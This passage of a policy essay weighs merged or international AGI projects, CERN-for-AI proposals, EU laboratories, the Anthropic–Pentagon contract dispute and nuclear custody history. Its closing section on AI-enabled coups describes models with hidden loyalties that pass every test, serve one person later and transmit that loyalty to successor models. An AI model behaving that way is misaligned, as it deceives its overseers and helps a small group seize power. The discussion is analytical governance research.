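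Katzke and Futerman also dispute the idea that a race is inevitable. They think superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their illustration of a trust dilemma, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

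The payoffs are only an illustration, and another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, with results just as bad for the United States. A government that cared only about its own survival would build, but it would hold back if inspections could bring the 20 percent below 10. Katzke and Futerman therefore put their hopes in verification, which an overseer can do without a joint developer.

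Rendall and colleagues share the worry about war but give reasons to doubt that it is likely. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is very close. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. The danger would rise if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

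They doubt that China is already racing, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that American-linked sources have almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and that much of the lobbying comes from the tech industry. They note that American policy hasn't been consistent with a race either, since the government has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

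Rendall and colleagues also reject Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead can provide time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to negotiate from strength, but he seems to assume that China would let it reach that position, and would then either accept American terms or lose a conflict that did tolerable damage. He also assumes that the US government would want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign of this in the Trump administration.

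Most of these objections are to racing, so they would apply to three American companies as well as to one. If China fears American superintelligence, it won't be much reassured that private firms are building it. A national monopoly adds a clearer sign that the state is involved, more resources, and fewer sites to attack. A monopoly set up to go slowly, and to let foreign inspectors confirm that it was doing so, might look less threatening than the present competition. MacAskill would also offer countries that stopped their own frontier training cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. China would have to believe that promise, which would be hard to enforce once the project had superintelligence.

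### Why the verdicts differ

Hadshar and Davidson oppose merging AGI projects into one because they expect the safety benefits to be modest and think the concentration of power would be extreme. Regulation and good security for several companies could achieve much of the same benefit. A single project would face no Western competitor, would work more closely with the government, and would have less reason to give anyone else access to its best systems. It might also make a coup easier to prepare. They have not seen safeguards that look strong enough, and they ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the safeguards it was given.

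Hadshar and Davidson's judgement depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 percent would care much more about any reduction in racing, and might accept more risk of dictatorship in return. But that person would also have to believe that merging reduces racing overall, and Hadshar and Davidson think it would probably make the race with China worse.

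MacAskill shares many of these doubts. He worries that an international project would be bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He supports one partly because several democracies would share control, and he expects each to demand protection against the others. Hadshar and Davidson were mostly considering a project tied to the US government, so they disagree with him less than it seems. Neither he nor they offer evidence that a monopoly would be safer than several companies under strict, well-enforced rules.

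Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between a good and a bad version of either. If there are several, they suggest requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. This would centralise an important part of oversight but leave development with the companies. If there is only one project, they suggest limiting it to pretraining and safety tests.

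The main problem with keeping several developers is that regulation may fail. Hadshar and Davidson admit that good rules are hard to write, especially in such a new field, and that without a merger the government might never control the race between companies. But regulating three companies and running a single project both depend on a competent government, so they expect a government to be able to do both well or neither.

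Some supporters of a merger argue that one will happen anyway, so it is better to design it early. Training costs are rising, and MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Hadshar and Davidson agree that rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If an AGI system costs $1 trillion to build and the market is worth $2.5 trillion (invented numbers again), two companies could each build one, split the market evenly and both make a profit.

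A company could also pull far ahead by automating its own research. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. This would keep competitors from falling too far behind, but it would also put powerful models in more hands. The government would have to impose the rule before the leader became powerful enough to refuse.

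## CERN for AI: shared research facility or sole developer

Governments that consider a merger too risky could instead fund a joint laboratory and leave the AI companies as they are. Many proposals for a "CERN for AI" describe such a laboratory, but others describe a body that would absorb or replace the leading companies. The real CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a good precedent only for a laboratory that operates alongside others, because its founders gave it no authority over physics research elsewhere.

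### CERN's rules

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to running laboratories for research on high-energy particles and supporting international cooperation in nuclear research. CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them available.

CERN's member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the Council that governs the laboratory. Most decisions need a simple majority. Appointing a director-general requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states, and admitting a new country requires the votes of all of them. A country pays only for the programmes it joins, and usually has no vote on the others. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

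The CERN Convention does not allow CERN to license accelerators, inspect other laboratories or stop a country from building a larger machine. CERN's laboratories are supposed to cooperate with national ones and avoid duplicating their work. For decades the United States ran a direct competitor, Fermilab's Tevatron, which was the world's most powerful particle collider until CERN's Large Hadron Collider overtook it in 2009. Physicists at both machines looked for the Higgs boson.

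The MAGIC paper uses CERN as a precedent for exclusive access. Physicists who need the Large Hadron Collider have to go to CERN, but only because nobody else has paid for a comparable machine. That exclusivity would be hard to copy in AI, where private companies already own most of the expensive computing hardware.

### Four meanings of the name

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI", and found that the label refers to very different things. They differ most in whether the laboratory would train frontier models and whether anyone else could still train them.

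**Shared computing for academics** is closest to the original CERN. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, says in *CERN for AI* that it has called for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure since 2018. The facility would supply chips to scientists, who would bring their own ideas. Groups of universities can perhaps afford a cluster costing $10 million to $100 million, but supporters of a larger facility consider that at least ten times too small.

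**A European competitor** to the big American companies would also have a commercial purpose. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations complained that earlier proposals focused too narrowly on science and academia. It argued that an institute with world-leading, trustworthy models could win Europe a market share worth trillions of euros.

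**A safety research institute** would study models built by others. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, says it could produce benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets that profit-seeking companies might not supply. It would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for access to them and to their training data. Leading companies have promised access to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises will achieve much without regulation. Even this modest version would therefore work much better if a regulator could order companies to open their models to it. Chatham House also worries that a separate institute would take safety researchers away from the laboratories where they could notice problems early.

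**A merged developer** would take over frontier training. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American nonprofit, describes a CERN for AI that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, overseen by a separate inspectorate. Of the four versions, only this one could end racing between companies, and only this one would require them to give up their own frontier training.

### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

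The most detailed European design is *Building CERN for AI*, in which the Centre for Future Generations proposes a laboratory to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. The laboratory would not have to lead the field from the start, but the centre wants it to eventually be able to extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems. The design therefore combines an academic facility with a European competitor.

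The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU's "AI Factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to computing, are much smaller. The blueprint puts the maximum computing investment per factory at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at a time when OpenAI was building clusters of over 100,000. The spending would have to continue because AI chips last about four years on average.

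#### Research

The research structure draws on that of ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. ARPA picks strong programme directors, gives them a hard problem and a deadline, and otherwise mostly leaves them alone. At a CERN for AI, a new director would spend three months defending a plan before the leadership and independent experts. If they approved it, the director could hire people and award grants for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed points.

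The Centre for Future Generations thinks the laboratory should be worth its cost even if only about one programme in ten succeeds. The laboratory would spend at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget on basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model or designing one with provable limits on its behaviour. The Centre fears that without a fixed minimum, money would shift towards projects with quick results.

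Universities and companies across Europe could do most of this work. In-house teams at a central site would handle sensitive research and large models, because a method for finding weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. CERN publishes everything, but this laboratory would have to keep some results secret.

#### Access to the models

The blueprint would change the way the laboratory shared its models as they became more dangerous:

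1. It would at first release models openly, so that small firms could build on them.
2. If a model was too dangerous to release openly, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon, qualified firms could license the weights in return for funding research. They would then sell products and services based on the model.
3. If even licensing was too risky, the laboratory would keep the weights and run the model for customers itself, through its own product team.

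The central body would therefore gain functions as its models grew more capable. Under open release, it would give up control over use and most of the income. In the third stage, it would build the model, decide who may use it and collect the revenue, which the designers expect could exceed the cost of the research. The body has a good security reason to keep the weights, but that doesn't require it to keep the income. The income could go to a separate fund owned by the member states, so that the people judging whether a model was safe to sell would not depend on the sales.

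#### Governance

National political representatives would sit on the governing board. The designers prefer open political control to a supposedly neutral board that governments influence behind the scenes. Companies could advise but not vote, and politicians would stay out of daily decisions. Two independent expert boards would advise the representatives, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models.

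The laboratory would set capability thresholds in advance, each with its own rules for security, release and governance. If a model passed a certain level, for instance, staff might need wider security clearances or a release might need an additional approval. Agreeing on these rules early is sensible because a board facing a powerful new model would be under great pressure to improvise.

The founding members would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive work, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work. The recommended legal form is a "joint undertaking", a public-private body that the EU can set up quickly. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing venture, has this form and was operating ten months after it was proposed. But it struggled to hire and had only 36 staff by the end of 2023,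 so the legal form alone will not make a laboratory as fast as a start-up.

Oversight of other developers is the main function the blueprint does not give the laboratory. The laboratory would have no compute threshold to enforce and no right to inspect or stop other developers. It might design tamper-resistant chips that help verify how people use AI hardware, but another body would have to carry out the verification.

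### Brundage's merger by stages

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, would build his version from the companies that already exist. A small group of companies and countries would start to pool their work, others would join, and the civilian project would eventually become the leading developer of advanced AI. He divides the process into four overlapping steps:

1. The members design and build highly secure chips and data centres, and have experts such as the US National Security Agency try to break in.
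2. They work together on safety. Companies test one another's models, use AI to speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for training stronger systems.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets, and scale AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They share the results with the world, partly through weaker versions of the best models.

The order matters because pooling the group's best methods before securing them would let thieves steal them all from one place. Before the third step, Brundage would also have governments and the public discuss how much risk is acceptable. They might decide, for example, whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability.

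Companies could merge gradually. One might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, a second might do the same, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. If the second company backed out, the first would have lost very little. Members could also sign pledges that took effect only after enough others had signed.

Brundage recognises that the project could concentrate power dangerously, and wants to separate the place where the AI runs from the people who decide what it does. High-stakes decisions would need approval from a wide range of groups. Some of these decisions might go to randomly chosen citizens, partly because a country with its own secret project could use its vote to slow the shared one. The proposal would centralise development while spreading control over use. Its success depends on whether the voters could stop the people with access to the machines.

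The sequence's weakness is that it includes no measure to slow AI progress during the first two steps. A company that gave 1 percent of its computing power to the project could keep racing with the other 99 percent. Brundage would get the "breathing room" he wants only after the project had accelerated and pulled far ahead. He calls the third step the most dangerous, but suspects that even a fairly reckless version of it would be safer than the present course.

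Brundage's proposal would not necessarily make rival projects illegal. It relies mainly on the project's lead in computing power and talent, and he suggests dividing its technical secrets among teams so that no single leaker could reveal them all. He concedes that dividing them too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He also leaves open how companies would sell the results and what to do about military AI, which he calls one of the hardest parts.

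### Oxford's plan for another frontier developer

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI researchers and some computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent.

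Abecassis and colleagues think such countries have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier could read their data, worsen the service or cut them off. If they avoid foreign models, they could fall behind economically and militarily. Downloading open models helps only partly, since governments may stop companies from releasing the most dangerous ones.

A partnership could share the cost of training, which does not depend on how many people later use the model. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford those sums, but the projections are uncertain and may be far too low. The blueprint notes that Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, while its own projection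 for that year was $1.1 billion.

The partnership would also try to bring researchers home. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people from those countries who now work for American companies, so it shows how many researchers the partnership could try to recruit but is little evidence of how many would come.

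The design is deliberately open-ended. The partnership would have a few core sites and shared computing elsewhere, and members could contribute money, chips, data or people. They would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them. Abecassis and colleagues say the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful, and they do not ask anyone else to stop development.

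| Design | Oversight | Building | Use | Benefit-holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | None over other laboratories | Shared machines, with no exclusive right | No military work | Results are public |
| Centre for Future Generations | Internal rules; no power over other developers | One laboratory among many | Laboratory releases, licenses or runs its models, depending on risk | Members and partners share; licensing income funds research |
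| Brundage | Wide public and government input into the project; rules for rivals left open | Merged project that leads the field | Civilian; wide access, often to weaker versions | Worldwide benefits; commercial terms left open |
| Abecassis and colleagues | No power over other developers | One more frontier developer | Members decide later | Members share, perhaps according to their contributions |

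The Oxford plan aims mainly at sovereignty and economic growth, but it also includes a safety argument. Many researchers dislike the secrecy of the leading companies, so a responsible public project might attract them, and companies might improve their own practices to compete. This is another race-to-the-top argument, with the same limits.

### What the European Union has set up

Von der Leyen told a Paris summit in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, argue that nothing the Commission had announced by early 2026 deserved the name. Both help run CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), and Hoos contributed to the Oxford blueprint. They attribute CERN's success to a binding treaty, independence from industry and the Commission, stable public funding, a concentrated site, a council of scientists and officials,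 and visiting researchers who take their knowledge home.

RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe, is meant to help scientists use AI and to support research on AI itself. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that the European Commission launched a pledging scheme for it in October 2026. Donors can supplement public research funding with computing power, models, software, data or training. Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral were among the first to pledge. RAISE therefore depends partly on the companies that a CERN for AI was supposed to offer an alternative to.

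The Centre for Future Generations had hoped for a more ambitious RAISE. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* asked the Commission to make RAISE an independent institution with its own research teams, and the main user of the publicly funded share of Europe's new data centres. The largest of these will be the "gigafactories", which supply computing power but have no research mission of their own. The EU opened a call for seven of them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026), and Abecassis and colleagues expected each to have more than 100,000 specialised chips.

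In October 2025, the Commission had also promised a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading AI developers together. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint laboratory that the Commission supports. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French president's announcement, calls it a historic public-private initiative. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI's mandate is to work on frontier models and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

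According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), the laboratory will be open and non-profit and study new designs, such as models of the physical world. It will have 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously, or roughly a tenth of one planned gigafactory.

If the chips were H100s and all ran at full speed on one model for a year, they could do about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is far above the limit in the MAGIC paper, which would make the run illegal, but Forethought's draft treaty would not require approval for it. In practice, a research laboratory would divide its chips among many experiments, and EFAI's first €1 billion is only about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations asked for. EFAI therefore looks more like a place to try new ideas than a challenger to the leading companies.

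None of these European bodies regulates other developers. The EU's AI Office regulates those that make general-purpose models, under the AI Act. Oversight and development are not fully separate, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also supports EFAI and RAISE and wants European AI to succeed.

### Is the idea a distraction?

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk think governments should stop discussing a CERN for AI. They argue that governments will not accept the version that could help a great deal with safety, and that the versions they might accept would do little.

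A pause combined with a merger of the leading companies could help a great deal, but their heads are bitter rivals. Even Mistral, the French developer, would probably resist merging into a larger project. Governments are more likely to fund a new public laboratory. Without a pause, that laboratory would probably stay two or three generations behind the frontier, where its good example would have little influence. A safety institute would also be easy to set up, but it could not make a company change its plans. These critics would prefer a treaty with "red lines" that no developer may cross, followed by an inspectorate to enforce them.

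The argument relies heavily on the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. The Centre for Future Generations would dispute this, as it claims that the AI industry spends only about 2 percent of its research budget on safety, compared with 50 to 90 percent in some other industries. Enforcement also needs research. A treaty could forbid models that deceive their overseers, but inspectors could not apply the rule without a reliable test for deception, which experts do not yet have.

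This is a good argument for a safety institute but a weaker one for a new frontier laboratory, because researchers can develop many tests on existing models if companies or regulators give them access.

Brundage replies that a few companies and countries could make AI safer by sharing security work even if the full merger never happened. Some company leaders may also be more willing to cooperate than the critics expect. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause to give regulation and society time to adjust. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", and his dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. But he was asked to suppose that every other big company had already agreed to pause, and getting that agreement is the hard part.

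Governments can also negotiate a treaty and pay for a laboratory at the same time. The EU had already passed its AI Act when the seven countries launched EFAI, so the laboratory can hardly have distracted the EU from passing that law. The critics' worry is more plausible for senior politicians, who have limited time and may prefer opening a laboratory to confronting the companies.

### One more competitor

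A new laboratory that trained frontier models would be one more place where an accident could happen. In the earlier invented example, three developers with independent risks of 5 percent each had about a 14 percent chance of at least one serious accident. A fourth developer with the same risk would raise that to almost 19 percent. To bring it back to 14 percent, the new laboratory's safety research would have to cut each of the other three developers' risks by about a third, to about 3.4 percent. That would happen only if those developers adopted the laboratory's findings.

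If the laboratory worked only on smaller models and had a 1 percent risk of its own, it would need to cut the others' risks to about 4.7 percent to offset that risk. This favours a facility that stays below the frontier, unless the most important research can only be done on the largest models. It also partly answers the distraction objection. A public laboratory two generations behind would have little influence over the leaders, but it would add little danger and could still produce useful tests and tools.

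CERN's rule that scientists publish everything would help with safety methods, because every developer could use them. But it would do harm if the laboratory found a much cheaper way to train powerful models, because weaker developers could catch up and the leading company would have less time to pause. The two security tiers in the European blueprint are a reasonable response, though staff would often have to decide whether a discovery was safe to publish before they fully understood its uses.

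A joint laboratory could also affect the chances of an international agreement. Abecassis and colleagues expect a country with frontier models to have more influence when governments write the rules. But that country would also lose more from a moratorium, because it would have to stop its own laboratory. European governments can support a strict compute threshold today with little effect on their own developers. After spending €30 billion on frontier models, they might ask for a higher threshold or an exemption.

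A country could avoid much of this conflict if the laboratory's founding law capped the size of the laboratory's training runs and required an outside regulator's approval to exceed the cap. CERN's founders similarly confined it to pure research and banned military work, although CERN never had to compete with companies for customers.

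## When the builder and the military customer are the same government

A national AGI project could hardly ban military work as CERN does, because its supporters want it partly for defence. The government would then both build the system and be its main military user. Those roles now belong to separate parties with a contract between them.

### What a supplier and a buyer can do

Suppose an air force wants a model that picks targets for drones, and a private company could train one. The company can refuse, or it can agree on the condition that, for example, a person approves every strike. It can also tell Congress or a newspaper what the air force has asked for. The air force can usually find another supplier, but a refusal delays it, and publicity makes it harder to do something unpopular in secret.

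The air force can protect itself too. It did not train the model and has no reason to hide the model's faults, so it can hire people to look for them and send the model back if they find any. It can also buy a competitor's model and compare the two. A company that expects these checks has a good reason to fix faults before delivery.

If the government owns the company, an engineer who refuses the work is disobeying an employer who is also the customer. Telling a newspaper about it may be a crime if the project is secret. Officials can still set written conditions, but they can also change them. Testers can still find faults, though a bad result embarrasses the government that built the model. If the project has absorbed every other developer, the government also has no competing model to buy.

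These checks are not guaranteed even when the builder is a separate company. A company that needs the money may accept any terms, and a hurried buyer may skip the tests. A government can also recreate some of the separation by giving building and buying to different departments. But neither department can switch to another supplier or customer, and both answer to the same president.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

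In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was a supplier in a dispute with its military customer, the U.S. Department of War. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling of 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

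In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that when lawmakers wrote existing surveillance law, they had not foreseen what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

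Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The court later pointed out that the label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential.

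Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. His formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded the company from contracts involving national security systems. By then the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, among others, had also moved to drop Claude.

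The government's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became hostile in the press. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits.

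The government backed away from the sabotage claim in court. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, change a model after delivery or switch it off. Its two limits were only terms in a contract, so it could not have enforced them by technical means. The buyer also had a working check, because the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Michael's memo did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden fault.

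#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two procurement laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation later that month. She said the government was free to stop using Claude but seemed to be punishing the company for public criticism, the German broadcaster DW reported. In August she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about sabotage by adversaries. In early September Michael replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

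The appeals court in Washington sided with the government under the other law, declining in April to suspend the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed a financial loss to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority called the exclusion reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

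On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges took key definitions from a dictionary, although Congress's wording suggests it had other threats in mind. On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still thought a rehearing likely, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case or the Supreme Court intervenes, the exclusion under the second law stands.

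### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's argument would apply to Anthropic even if the company had no intent to sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case, argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. By this reasoning, a vendor that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it puts operations at risk, whatever its motives. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department made the same point in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company". The majority in Washington also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

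The democratic part of this argument is strong. Nobody elected Amodei, whereas voters can at least remove a president. A different chief executive might use the same power to refuse to defend an ally, or to demand a higher price in the middle of a war. But the government could have avoided Anthropic's conditions by buying from someone else, and Lin agreed that it had the right to do so. The argument supports a right to change suppliers much better than a ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic.

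A promise to stick to lawful uses also offers limited protection. The executive makes the first judgement about what the law allows, often in secret, and the courts may not hear about it for years. If surveillance law has fallen behind AI, as Amodei argues, some uses may be lawful only because Congress did not foresee them. The best remedy is for Congress to update the law. Until it does, a supplier's refusal to allow such uses may bring the gap to public attention.

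One company's refusal is an inconvenience when there are five comparable suppliers, but a sole supplier's refusal amounts to a veto over national defence, which makes the case for overriding it much stronger. DW noted that before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military work. A merger of the leading labs would make the position of sole supplier permanent, strengthening the government's reasons for controlling the supplier and removing the competitors that would have made control unnecessary.

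Anthropic's refusal had limited effect on what the military could do. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But Anthropic was a company with its own lawyers and could sue, and the government had to produce emails and memos, so the public learned what the Pentagon had asked for and what it had threatened. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers and former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The same disagreement between two offices of a secret government project would probably have led to no lawsuit and no published record.

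### How civilians lost custody of the bomb

The United States has already tried to separate a weapon's builder from its military user within the same government, because the Manhattan Project had combined them. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the project in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command the next month. Companies and universities ran many of the sites under contract, but Groves was in charge. In 1945 he set up the committee that recommended target cities, and he drafted the order of 25 July to drop the bombs as they became ready. That month, about 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman to give Japan detailed terms and a chance to surrender first. They sent it through the project's channels, and it never reached Truman.

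Truman tightened his control on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, by ordering that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express approval. The War Department then backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run a new atomic agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress chose a civilian alternative from Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. On 1 January 1947 a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories, plants and bombs. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who had led the consultants on international control.

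The act gave the armed forces a formal voice through a Military Liaison Committee, which the Commission had to consult and keep informed on the military uses of atomic energy. If the committee objected to something the Commission did or failed to do, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take the matter to the president. The armed forces could not give the Commission orders, and only the president could tell it to hand over a bomb.

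In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, defence officials asked for custody of the stockpile. Truman refused. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. But in April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman gave the air force nine bomb cores. From 1953 President Eisenhower let the armed forces hold more and more weapons, first overseas and later at home, and they had most of the stockpile by the time he left office in 1961. President Johnson ordered the transfer of the remaining finished weapons in February 1967, twenty years after the Commission had taken over the stockpile.

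The main reason for moving bombs from civilian to military custody was speed. An early bomb took dozens of specialists about two days to assemble, so collecting the core from a civilian guard added little delay. After the Soviet Union built its own bombs, and then missiles, American planners expected to have only hours or minutes to respond, and a handover looked dangerous. In the later 1950s designers also began to seal the core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer keep it while the air force kept the rest. As the stockpile grew into the thousands and spread to bases around the world, a civilian custodian at an air base became close to a formality.

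Electronic locks later restored some central control. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that soldiers who had a weapon could not arm it without the code.

The other half of the separation has lasted, and civilian agencies still design and build American nuclear weapons. The armed forces have never regained ownership of the laboratories they gave up in 1947. The directors of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable.

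It is less clear how much this restrained anyone. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, as did three of the five commissioners. Truman heard their objections and overruled them three months later. In 1954 the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that examined, among other things, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Civilian builders could make a president listen to an argument he might otherwise have missed, but they could not stop him. Congress had designed the system to keep generals under the president's control, so it offers little protection if the president is the danger.

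AI would be harder to keep in civilian custody. A civilian agency could hold the model weights on its own computers and let officers send in questions, which might work for planning or intelligence. But a drone that has lost its radio link needs a model on board. Once the armed forces have thousands of such copies, civilians would again lose custody and have to rely on something like the coded locks. The pressure for speed would probably also return sooner than in the 1950s, since AI systems can react much faster than people.

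### What a government project does to the risk of a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in a democracy. They identify three ways AI could reduce a coup leader's need for other people's help.

The simplest way to seize power with AI is to replace people with systems that openly obey one leader. A president might insist, for example, that military robots put his commands above everyone else's, with only nominal legal limits. He would no longer need the soldiers and officials who might have refused an illegal order, or the workers whose strikes have sometimes brought down a new regime.

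AI systems could also have **hidden loyalties**. Someone at a developer could train a model to behave normally in every test and serve that person later. If AI does most of the developer's research, the compromised model could pass its loyalty to its successors without any employee noticing, and one of those successors could eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already trained models with hidden behaviour that survived ordinary safety training, so part of this is possible now.

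A few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan, design weapons, win over the public or break into military systems. They might not need to match the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

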